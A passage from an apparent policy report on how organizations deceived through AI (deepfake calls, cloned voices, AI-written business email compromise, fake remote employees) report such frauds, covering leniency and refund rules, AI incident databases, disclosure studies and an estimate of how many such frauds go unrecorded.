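Wei and Heim conclude from nine industries that few reporting systems manage both to learn from events and to hold someone accountable, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering information. They recommend running separate systems. Lee Dixon and Frase (2024) add in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting alone missed incidents in American health care and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend requiring reports of serious events and using voluntary channels for everything else. Denmark's system, which pairs a duty to report with protection for reporters, is the best-documented success in aviation and supports using both.

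### A lower fine for those who confess

Leniency has a longer record in competition law. Firms in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices, and the US Justice Department offers not to prosecute the first member that confesses. In 1993 it made this offer much more generous and predictable. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first, so the offer can break up a cartel even if they would all be better off staying quiet.

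Testing whether leniency works is difficult because nobody can count secret cartels. Suppose 100 exist, 10 new ones form each year, and the authorities catch 10% of all cartels each year. They find 10 a year, and the total stays at 100. If leniency raises the chance of detection to 16%, they find 16 in the first year. The number of cartels then shrinks, and discoveries gradually fall back towards 10 a year, the rate at which new ones form. If discoveries settle below 10, fewer cartels must be forming. A jump followed by a lasting fall below the old level therefore suggests that leniency both exposes cartels and deters them.

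Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied a model of cartel behavior to every indictment and similar charge over a 20-year span and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. The European evidence is weaker. Economists found no sign that the European Commission's first leniency program, from 1996, made collusion harder. By one estimate, 80% to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had begun investigating, which suggests that many firms confess because they expect to be caught.

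Unlike a cartel member, a deceived organization has no accomplices who might confess first. The criminal will not report the fraud, and the police are seldom already investigating it. The nearest equivalent to a race to confess is the risk that a supplier, bank or former employee will reveal the fraud first. Leniency alone does not make that more likely, so we can learn little from the American cartel results about how deceived firms would respond to it.

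Environmental law offers a closer comparison, because a firm there can confess alone. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or cut the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. It can still recover any money they saved by breaking the rules. Many companies have used the policy, but in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported tended to be more minor than those the agency uncovered itself, and often concerned paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to confess if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A lower fine therefore seems to work best when the firm already expects an inspection, and police forces do not inspect companies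 for undisclosed payment fraud.

The US Treasury and Justice Department both give credit to offenders who report themselves. Paying a person or group under US sanctions can be illegal even if the payer did not know who they were. In ransomware cases, the Treasury has said since 2020 that it will treat a prompt and complete report to law enforcement as a significant mitigating factor. The Justice Department may decline to prosecute a company that discloses a crime, cooperates and puts things right.

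A company that has only paid a fake invoice has usually committed no offense, so credit for reporting doesn't help it. A company that has hired a fake employee from North Korea may have breached sanctions by paying the salary, and the risk of a penalty could keep it quiet. Credit might persuade it to report, but not if it is sure nobody will find out, because then it expects no penalty. No study has measured whether credit leads more deceived firms to report.

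### Money back for victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule covers individuals, businesses with fewer than 10 staff and a small turnover or balance sheet, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. In response to the complaint that refunds reward carelessness, banks can refuse to refund victims who were grossly negligent, unless they are vulnerable.

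Refunds give victims a strong reason to report. Victims can claim up to 13 months after the last payment, but they must report promptly once they discover the fraud and either tell the police or let the bank do so. A British micro-business that discovers a fake invoice after two months can still expect most or all of its money back, whereas an American firm that asks the FBI to help freeze a payment has only a few days before its chances of recovery decline. In the earlier inequality, the refund rule keeps R, the money a firm can expect to recover by reporting, from falling to zero with time.

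Suppose a bakery with six employees pays £20,000 to an impostor. If it expects a refund of all but the bank's excess of up to £100, it gains by reporting unless the publicity and trouble would cost it about £20,000. Few small businesses would expect them to cost that much, particularly when the bank has no reason to publicize the claim. An engineering firm with 50 employees and the same loss has no right to this refund, and Arup would have been far outside the scheme by every criterion.

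The refund plausibly increases reporting, but this is untested. A rise in claims could mean more fraud, and victims who tell their bank may not appear in police figures if the bank doesn't pass on the details. Because businesses must have fewer than 10 staff to qualify, researchers could compare those just below the limit with those just above it, before and after October 2024. If the smaller firms began reporting a greater share of their losses and the larger ones did not, the refund would be the obvious explanation.

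### Protections for reporting cyberattacks

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyberthreats with the government or with one another. According to *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the act shields companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, keeps the information out of public records requests, preserves the confidentiality of their legal advice, and bars regulators from using what they shared to penalize them.

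These protections come close to what a deceived organization might want, but the act protects technical information about attacks. This can include a method of tricking staff into letting someone past a security control, so a phishing email or a lookalike web address would probably qualify. The fact that the company then paid $2 million is not a threat indicator. A caller with a cloned voice who persuades an authorized employee to make a payment may not have defeated any security control.

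The act's protection has also become unreliable. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it some weeks later, but only until 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). A stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035 through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

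In early December 2026, a lawyer can't tell a company whether information it shares at Christmas will have the same protection. The 2025 lapse might show whether the protection affects how much companies share. If it does, companies should have shared less during those weeks and more once Congress restored the protection. A small drop would not prove much, because many companies would have expected Congress to restore it.

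Another American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), pairs protection with a duty, as Denmark did. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court, regulators can't base a penalty solely on it, and it is exempt from public records requests. The duty takes effect only with a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its deadline of October 2025 and moved the target to May 2026, so there has been little time to gather evidence of the law's effects. The proposal covers only incidents that seriously affect a computer system or its data, which would leave out most payments that staff are tricked into making.

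Since 30 May 2025, Australian businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million have had to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours. A "limited use" rule covers these reports and information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. Broadly, officials can use this information to respond to the attack and help others, but not to bring civil or regulatory action against the company for most other breaches of the law. Regulators can still gather the same facts by other means, so the rule provides a form of use immunity rather than a full safe harbour.

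The design is sensible, but even an accurate count of the first year's reports could not show whether the protection works. Australia had no comparable duty before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and nobody knows how many businesses paid a ransom without reporting it. The duty and the protection also began together, as in Denmark, so the count cannot separate their effects. A better test would be whether companies volunteer more about incidents they have no duty to report.

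### Safe harbours that reward security

Several American states have laws that the press and lawyers call cybersecurity safe harbours, but these do not reward reporting. The laws in Ohio, Utah and Connecticut protect businesses based on what they did before the attack. Ohio's 2018 law gives a business a defense against certain lawsuits over a data breach if it had a written security program that met a recognized standard. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut barred courts that year from awarding punitive damages against such businesses in many cases.

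Safe harbour laws could affect reporting indirectly, because a business that is confident of its defense has less to fear from lawsuits if it discloses a breach. But they don't help a business with poor security, which probably has the most reason to hide a breach. They also seem unlikely to matter to a firm that lost only its own money, since few people could sue it.

### How the rules compare

The evidence is strongest for rules that combine a duty to report with protection or, for breaches, impose a duty alone. It is weaker for rules that only reduce penalties, and there is none yet for most of the newer schemes. In the table, "shown" means that reports rose by more than other changes could easily explain, not that the rule would have the same effect on payment fraud.

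| Verdict | Rule | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to raise reporting | Duty to tell a regulator about data breaches | Notifications rose about eightfold in Australia |
| Shown to raise reporting | Denmark's duty, immunity and secrecy for aviation staff | Like-for-like reports roughly tripled among controllers and rose by more than 75% among pilots |
| Shown to raise reporting, less firmly | NASA as a neutral recipient of pilots' reports | The FAA's own program had failed, but other things changed too |
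| Shown to expose wrongdoing, not fraud losses | Leniency for American cartels | Pattern of cases fits, but the method relies on accomplices |
| Plausible but untested for deceived firms | Lower fines for self-reported environmental violations | Mostly minor violations, and more confessions after inspections |
| Plausible but untested | British refunds for payment fraud | Strong incentive, but only for the smallest organizations |
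| Plausible but untested | FBI help with freezing payments | Complaints did not clearly rise after the recovery team began work |
| Plausible but untested | Protections under CIRCIA | Too new, and unlikely to cover most payment fraud |
| Plausible but untested | Australia's limited-use rule | No earlier figures for comparison |
| Plausible but untested | Treasury and Justice Department credit | Relevant only if the victim may have broken the law |
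| Aimed at something else | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protects the sharing of technical threat information |
| Aimed at something else | Ohio, Utah and Connecticut safe harbours | Reward security practice before an attack |

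## Which AI-enabled deceptions reach the AI incident databases?

Police and regulators may learn of more deceptions under better reporting rules, but they seldom publish individual cases. Researchers studying how criminals use AI often turn to AI incident databases, public collections of events in which an AI system was implicated in harm. Volunteers and software compile the two best-known databases mostly from news reports, so a deceived organization usually appears in them only if a journalist has written about it.

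### How the databases work

Contributors submit articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each describes an incident and group the reports about the same event. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that an incident can be an alleged harm or a near miss. A company that recognized a cloned voice as fake and hung up could therefore appear in the database, but only if somebody wrote about it.

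A fairly small group submits most of the material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of these people submit articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find foreign reports.

Incident numbers in the database had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, and the database is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular review by one of the editors, lists 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for the following three months (Atherton, 2026), and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026).

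Atherton warns against treating such numbers as a measure of how often harm occurs. After he noticed reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched older local press coverage, which added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the database. If he spent a month searching for fraud against companies, the database would probably show a sudden increase in those cases.

The OECD's monitor takes groups of articles about the same AI-related event from a news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated stories. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries earlier in the year, and more than a third were hazards.

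Automation also inflates the count. The software processes articles in a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can create a new entry. The Arup fraud made news in February, May and December 2024, which could have produced three entries. The monitor also picks up trend stories that aren't about a single event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three separate cases after removing duplicates and trend stories.

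The language models can also be too lenient about what counts as an incident. One AI-written explanation on the OECD site describes an account of job losses as "unverified and anonymous" but still classes it as an incident.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked the monitor's entries in September 2026, kept only those where AI had contributed to actual harm, and merged the duplicates. That left 6,129 entries, or about 36% of the total. Some of the removed entries were real incidents that another database already listed, so the monitor's error rate is lower than 64%, but its raw count still greatly overstates the number of incidents.

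Companies can report AI attacks in confidence through MITRE's scheme, so it does not depend on the press. MITRE does not appear to publish how many reports it receives or how many concern payment fraud, so little is publicly known about how much companies use the scheme. The other two databases rely on public sources, so a confidential report to MITRE adds nothing to their counts.

### The victims who appear

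Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, Atherton grouped 27 under scams, impersonation and the services that support them. Most titles in this group describe attempts to deceive individuals. Scammers used an AI-made picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee, and cloned a daughter's voice to convince a Californian mother that her child had been kidnapped. A British man lost £140,000 after a fake video of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis promoted a cryptocurrency scheme.

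Organizations appear occasionally. In Incident 1502, someone tried to impersonate the chief executive of Veriff, an online identity-verification company, using live deepfake video on WhatsApp. The attempt took place in May 2025 and entered the database about a year later. In Incident 1067, according to the AI Incident Database, someone used AI to alter their face on video calls and reportedly defrauded two companies of more than $5.6 million. The companies were buying claims against the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX from people who said it owed them money.

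Criminals probably target far more individuals than firms, which would explain much of the imbalance. But individuals and firms also have different reasons to talk. A parent fooled by a cloned voice can warn other parents through the local news and will mostly meet with sympathy, while a finance director fooled the same way may lose customers or a job. Failed attempts are easier to admit, and a company that sells identity checks may even benefit from publicizing one.

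Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favor sudden, dramatic and novel events that clearly involve AI and have outspoken, English-speaking victims with resources. Arup's case had most of these features. A later fraud that used the same trick on a smaller firm would be less newsworthy, even if it were more typical.

Mengesha and colleagues also searched both databases for large financial firms that had suffered data breaches through AI-enabled attacks:

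| | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 1 | 2 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 3 | 4 |
| Breaches of all kinds at such firms in Verizon's survey | 117 | 50 |

They assume that sophisticated attackers now use AI almost everywhere, if only to write an email or correct some code. If so, the databases capture very few of these attacks. But a journalist would not report an attack as an AI incident just because a chatbot corrected some code, so part of the gap comes from defining AI-enabled attacks very broadly. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public evidence could not show whether such attacks were becoming more or less harmful.

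### Six filters

The table shows how two kinds of deception could fail at each of the six filters in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel.

| Filter | Payment made after a fake video call | Fake employee |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody checks with the real executive for weeks | The impostor does the job well and nobody suspects |
| Attribution | The criminals were on screen briefly and nobody recorded the call | The interview took place a year ago |
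| Recording | The police file it as ordinary fraud | The personnel file shows only a dismissal |
| Disclosure | The firm tells only its bank | The firm fears it has breached sanctions |
| Capture | The story runs only in a local paper | A court case mentions the employer only as "a technology company" |
| Scope | The report never mentions AI | The employer cannot point to any harm |

The filters affect one another. A firm that never works out how the criminals deceived it has less to disclose, and journalists have less reason to write about the case.

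### Deceptions that nobody notices

A fake employee can stay hidden for much longer than a fraudulent payment. For example, North Koreans take remote technology jobs under false identities, and their salaries help fund the state. American accomplices often keep the employer's laptop at a US address so that the worker seems to be logging in from there. The FBI issued two public warnings about these workers in 2025, including one about workers extorting money over stolen data.

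AI can help such an applicant get through the interview. In its general advice about fake applicants, the FBI describes people who alter their voices on video calls, where the lips may not match the speech or a cough may be heard but not seen. It says these applicants generally seem to want access to private computer networks, and that the direct financial losses do not appear to be large. If the employer gets competent work for the salary it pays, it has no missing money to investigate.

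An employer may discover that a worker is fake only when the worker demands a ransom or an investigator calls. By then, the employer may have deleted any recording of the interview, and nobody can establish whether the face or voice was real. The case can still enter the records as one involving a fake employee, but not as an AI-enabled deception.

The FBI's statistics do not separate employers deceived by fake applicants from other victims. Its definition of employment fraud covers job seekers who believe they have a real job and lose money, but it discusses fake applicants under the same heading. In 2025, 691 employment complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) mentioned AI, but the published figures do not show how many came from employers.

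### Deceptions whose AI nobody recognizes

In 2025 only 135 of the 24,768 complaints to IC3 about business email compromise (BEC) mentioned AI. These complaints accounted for $30.3 million of the $3.05 billion in reported BEC losses. The share was higher in most of the other categories that matter here:

| Type of crime | Complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
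|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| BEC | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All complaints to IC3 | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI. The label therefore depends on what victims noticed or suspected. It can miss AI use that a victim didn't notice, and it can include a fake that a criminal made by hand. Investment fraud may have a high share partly because criminals often promise profits from AI trading software, and a complaint about such a scheme would mention AI even if nobody had used any.

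For BEC, missed cases are probably the larger problem. An email written by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email, so the victim has no sign of AI to report. Criminals can now avoid the clumsy English that used to give them away, and the better the tool works, the less likely anyone is to mention that it was used. A cloned voice may leave only the employee's memory of a phone call. Victims have the best chance of recognizing AI in a video meeting, especially if they later compare notes with the person who seemed to be on screen.

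The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved, on the grounds that complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. That is weak evidence, because the gap would look the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases. The claim is plausible for BEC too, but the FBI's figures do not show how many of the other 24,633 BEC complaints involved AI.

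The average loss in BEC complaints that mentioned AI was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all BEC complaints. Criminals may save elaborate fakes for larger targets, or firms may investigate larger losses more thoroughly and so discover the AI. Only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a few very large thefts could also explain the difference.

The 135 may also leave out some BEC complaints that did mention AI. The crime types in the FBI's breakdown add up to about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, and some of the remaining 8,900 or so could have come from deceived firms.

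### Records that stay private

Someone who recognizes that AI was used still has to record it where others can find it. IC3 assigns each complaint a single crime type, and the AI label can be added only after a type has been selected. The FBI's tables for older victims show that it did not collect information on AI use in 2023 or 2024, so an American firm that reported a cloned voice in those years does not appear in the AI statistics. Ransomware victims who report directly to an FBI field office are missing from IC3's count.

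Even a complete record of a deception may not reach an incident database. The victims behind the 135 BEC complaints had noticed the fraud, mentioned AI and told an authority, but the FBI publishes the complaints only as a total. Without a public account of each case, database editors cannot turn that total into 135 incidents. The firms might reasonably believe they have reported the deception, even though researchers will not find it in an incident database.

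Journalists can fill some of this gap when a case reaches court or the police hold a press conference. Otherwise, someone at the firm has to talk. Disclosure is therefore the stage where a deceived organization has the most control over whether its case becomes public.

### From news story to database entry

A public case can still be left out of a database if the news feed or a volunteer misses it. Editors of the AI Incident Database can add old cases, as Atherton did for Kosovo, but only if they decide to look for them.

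The databases' definitions should exclude few AI-enabled frauds. Paeth and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes malicious uses such as deepfakes, even though the technology worked as its user intended. The OECD's definition covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction. A case in which a fake employee has done no obvious damage is harder to classify, although it might fit the OECD's hazard category.

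The larger problem is deciding what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that journalists often merge similar events into a single story, without the details an editor would need to separate them. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database about deepfake investment scams against Americans in 2025. Their software estimated that these entries covered between 23 and 970,166 victims. The upper figure is not credible as a count of known victims, but such a wide range shows that the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of victims. The American prosecution over fake chief executives and lawyers could likewise be recorded as a single incident, although it involved several corporate victims.

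The editors also depend on what public sources contain. Paeth and colleagues argue that some uncertainty would remain even if reporting were compulsory, because companies may not have kept the relevant logs or may never have known which AI system was involved. A deceived firm normally lacks this information, because it hears the fake voice but has no access to the software that made it.

### How often companies report AI incidents themselves

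Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies that make or use AI systems tell investors when those systems cause harm. They collected 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They identified the organizations that had provided or deployed the AI, and gathered 18,229 filings from the 328 that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

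Two versions of the AI model Claude sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or fraud. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shared types let the researchers check whether a company had warned of a type of risk before an incident and whether it warned of it in its next filing.

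Only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the event. In half of these, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%), 27 of them in the filings companies make when something important happens and six in regular annual or quarterly reports.

The abstract's statement that companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents is easy to misread, because the 33 cases are a share of the 1,901 matched incidents, not of all 9,001. The study covered only SEC filings, so a company that admitted a failure on its blog or told a regulator would still count as silent. The law did not require companies to disclose the many incidents that would not have mattered to investors. Because every incident in the sample had reached a database, the study cannot show how many never did.

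The study is only indirect evidence about deceived organizations, because a deceived firm is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI. Arup, for example, did not make or operate the deepfake software that fooled its employee, so under the study's definitions it would be an "AI subject", one of those harmed. When criminals place deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the researchers look for a warning in Meta's filings, not in the filings of firms that believed the advertisements.

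A company that deploys an AI can occasionally also be the organization deceived. In Incident 1510 of the AI Incident Database, Meta's AI support assistant reportedly enabled outsiders to take over prominent Instagram accounts. If the outsiders did this by deceiving the assistant, Meta was both the deployer and a deceived organization.

The 1.7% cannot be used as the reporting rate for deceived firms. The many that have no investors to inform may disclose even less, since they have more to be embarrassed about. But a listed company that loses its own money suffers direct financial harm, which investors care about more than harm to a stranger who used its chatbot. The findings on fraud fit this reasoning. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk in 42% of the matched fraud incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because most of the harm fell on the scams' victims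 and little on the company whose AI system criminals had misused.

A poll by HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells security for AI systems, suggests that reluctance to report breaches is common. Of the 250 IT and security leaders polled, 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported compulsory disclosure. The poll also found that 31% did not know whether their organization had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months.

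These figures are weak evidence about AI-enabled deception. The poll covered attacks on companies' own AI systems, such as malicious code hidden in a model that staff had downloaded, not fraud in which criminals used AI against the company. The results are also hard to reconcile. If 31% did not know whether they had had a breach, at most 69% knew that they had. For 53% to have kept a breach from that year secret, more than three-quarters of the 69% (53 ÷ 69) must have done so. Respondents were probably also thinking of earlier years or other kinds of breach. The 31% is the more useful number, since people in charge of security would be expected to know, and it suggests that many AI-related events go undetected or unattributed.

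### Who has to report under AI laws

The table gives the details of the EU, Californian and New York laws on reporting AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose AI models that pose the greatest risks | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and some deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Originally August 2026 |
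| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar group of developers | Similar events | January 2027 |

Article 73's start date depends on when the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required AI incident reports as of May 2026.

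A firm in Arup's position would not have to file a report under any of these laws. The criminals deployed the AI, but they will not report it. The developer of the model they used might have a duty to report, but only if it knew of the fraud and the fraud was serious enough. SB 53 counts financial damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion in a single incident, about 39 times Arup's loss. Criminals can also use face-swapping software from small developers that the American laws do not cover.

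An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants in the EU comes closer to having a duty to report, since the AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and the employer is the deployer of the screening tool. But it would have to report only serious incidents that the tool led to, such as violations of applicants' fundamental rights. A fake applicant's use of AI to forge an identity would not by itself qualify, even if the applicant got through the screening.

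Reports under these laws may not reach the public either. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and that the two American laws do not require public disclosure. Even when a developer reports a serious fraud involving its model, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor will probably learn of it only if someone tells the press.

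## How large is the gap in the data on AI-enabled deception of organizations?

In 2025 the FBI received 135 complaints of business email compromise (BEC) that mentioned AI. Criminals almost certainly used AI in many more of these frauds, because some victims never complained and others never realized that AI was involved. Depending on which plausible guess one makes about the missing cases, the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000.

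### The calculation

The estimate needs four numbers. N is the number of BEC complaints, F is the number that mention AI, A is the true share of these frauds in which the criminal used AI, and r is the reporting rate. If victims report a fraction r of the frauds they notice, they noticed N ÷ r frauds in all, and AI played a part in A × N ÷ r of them. Dividing by F gives the number of real cases behind each recorded one:

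multiplier = (A × N / F) ÷ r

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | 24,768 | FBI count for 2025 |
| F | 135 | FBI count, which depends on what victims noticed |
| A | 2%, 14% or 40% | Assumed, with the two higher values borrowed from studies of emails |
| r | 50%, 20% or 10% | Assumed: 10% is typical of surveys, 20% is the rate among Hive's victims, and 50% allows for the FBI's help in recovering money |

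The next table gives the multiplier for each combination.

| | 50% of victims report | 20% report | 10% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in 2% of frauds | 7 | 18 | 37 |
| AI used in 14% | 51 | 130 | 260 |
| AI used in 40% | 150 | 370 | 730 |

The lowest multiplier implies about 1,000 AI-enabled frauds in 2025, the middle one about 17,000 and the highest about 99,000.

In the middle case, most of the gap comes from victims who report the fraud but not the AI. If criminals used AI in 14% of frauds, about 3,470 complaints should have mentioned it, nearly 26 times as many as did. Victims who don't report at all widen the gap by only another factor of five, so a law that made every victim report would close the smaller part of it. If criminals used AI in only 2% of frauds, unreported frauds would account for the larger part whenever fewer than about 27% of victims report.

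N also includes some victims that are not organizations. According to the FBI, people aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the BEC complaints, although some may have been filing for an employer. Leaving all of them out would lower each multiplier by at most 18%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in A and r. The multiplier applies only to frauds that victims noticed, and to the number of cases rather than the money lost. If firms report large thefts more often than small ones, the share of losses missing from the data is smaller than the share of cases missing.

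### How much business email compromise uses AI

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on A. It studies emails that criminals sent between February 2022 and April 2025, using data from the email security company Barracuda, which collaborated on the research. Nobody can know for certain whether a chatbot wrote a particular email, but people almost certainly wrote the ones sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If detection software flags any of those as AI-written, it is a false alarm, and the researchers can allow for the same rate of false alarms in later emails.

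Suppose the software flags 4% of the old emails and 18% of the new ones (these numbers are invented). If it catches every AI-written email, the true share of AI-written emails among the new ones is (18 − 4) ÷ (100 − 4), or about 15%. If it catches only 80% of them, the true share is (18 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4), or about 18%.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of BEC emails in April 2025. The researchers took these figures from the most precise of three detectors and regard them as minimums. The 14% is probably too low for 2025 as a whole, since the share was still rising in April. It also covers only the text of emails, so it misses a fraud in which a person wrote the email and a cloned voice confirmed it by phone. But people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like chatbots, which would cause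 more false alarms than the 2022 emails suggest.

The 40% comes from a security vendor, VIPRE. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports that this was the share among the BEC emails VIPRE detected, and that AI likely wrote the whole message in only some of them. A newer report from the software company Kaseya also gives 40%, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. But Kaseya was quoting "industry research", which may well be VIPRE's, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. No study supports the 2%, which allows for the possibility that AI is less common in successful frauds than in the emails criminals send.

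### Why an AI-written email is not a successful fraud

Most fraudulent emails fail. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft found a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and told accounts departments to pay fake invoices of nearly $50,000. Microsoft saw signs that the criminals had used AI. The campaign's emails outnumbered a year of business email compromise (BEC) complaints to the FBI by about 40 to 1. VIPRE attributed 49% of the 226 million spam emails it detected to BEC, or about 111 million, which suggests a very loose definition of BEC. A study of emails gives most weight to the criminals who send the most, whether or not anyone pays them.

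To get from emails to frauds, researchers need to know how often AI-written emails succeed compared with other emails. If AI wrote 14% of BEC emails and those emails are k times as likely to succeed as the rest, the share of successful frauds that used AI is

A = 0.14k ÷ (0.14k + 0.86)

| Success of AI-written emails compared with others | Share of successful frauds that used AI |
|---|---|
| One-eighth as likely | 2% |
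| Equally likely | 14% |
| Three times as likely | 33% |
| Four times as likely | 39% |

In the main estimate, 2% therefore corresponds to AI-written emails being about an eighth as effective as other emails, and 40% to their being about four times as effective.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), an experiment with emails tailored to each recipient, 54% of people clicked on emails from a fully automated system, the same share as for emails by human experts, and 56% clicked when a person checked the AI's work. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested 7,700 people and found that AI-personalized emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, whether a person or a language model had written the generic version. So AI seems to help criminals mainly by making it easier to research each target,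 and polished wording alone may add little.

For a click to lead to a payment, an accounts clerk must believe the request and get it past any second approver, and the bank must release the money. Barracuda's analysis found that AI-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as human ones, which suggests that criminals were using AI to refine an existing method. It is reasonable to start by assuming that AI-polished emails succeed as often as human-written ones, though the success rate could be three times as high where AI has researched the target. The 40% in the main estimate would require an even larger advantage, or much more use of AI than Hao and colleagues detected.

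### When a range is too wide to use

Mengesha and colleagues advise against estimating a quantity if the top of its plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. The multiplier ranges from 7.3 to 734, which is exactly at that limit.

A broader definition would raise the multiplier above the threshold. If any use of AI counted, and AI were as common in BEC as Mengesha and colleagues assume it is in sophisticated attacks on financial firms, A would be close to 100%. With a reporting rate of 10%, the multiplier would then be about 1,800.

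The range may also be too wide, because A and r are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Mengesha and colleagues describe a way to combine uncertain inputs, each with a central value that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. Here A would be about 9%, give or take a factor of 4.5, and r about 22%, give or take a factor of 2.2. If the two errors are independent, the multiplier is about 73, with a 95% range of roughly 13 to 400. This 30-fold range would pass their test. But the estimates of A and r are guesses that no sample supports, so the narrower range may be no more reliable. The true number of cases is probably at least several times the recorded number, but nobody can say whether it is ten times or several hundred.

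Mengesha and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to find out how many Americans lose money to deepfake investment scams each year. They took their minimum from the AI Incident Database, which had 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. For a fuller figure, they used complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-made media. There were about 42,000 of these complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025.

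To account for victims who didn't complain, they used a 2021 study by Anderson, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local organization that handles complaints about businesses. Since that is roughly one in 20, they multiplied the number of complaints by 20 and estimated about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. They cautioned that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes, and that Anderson's surveys dated from 2005 to 2017.

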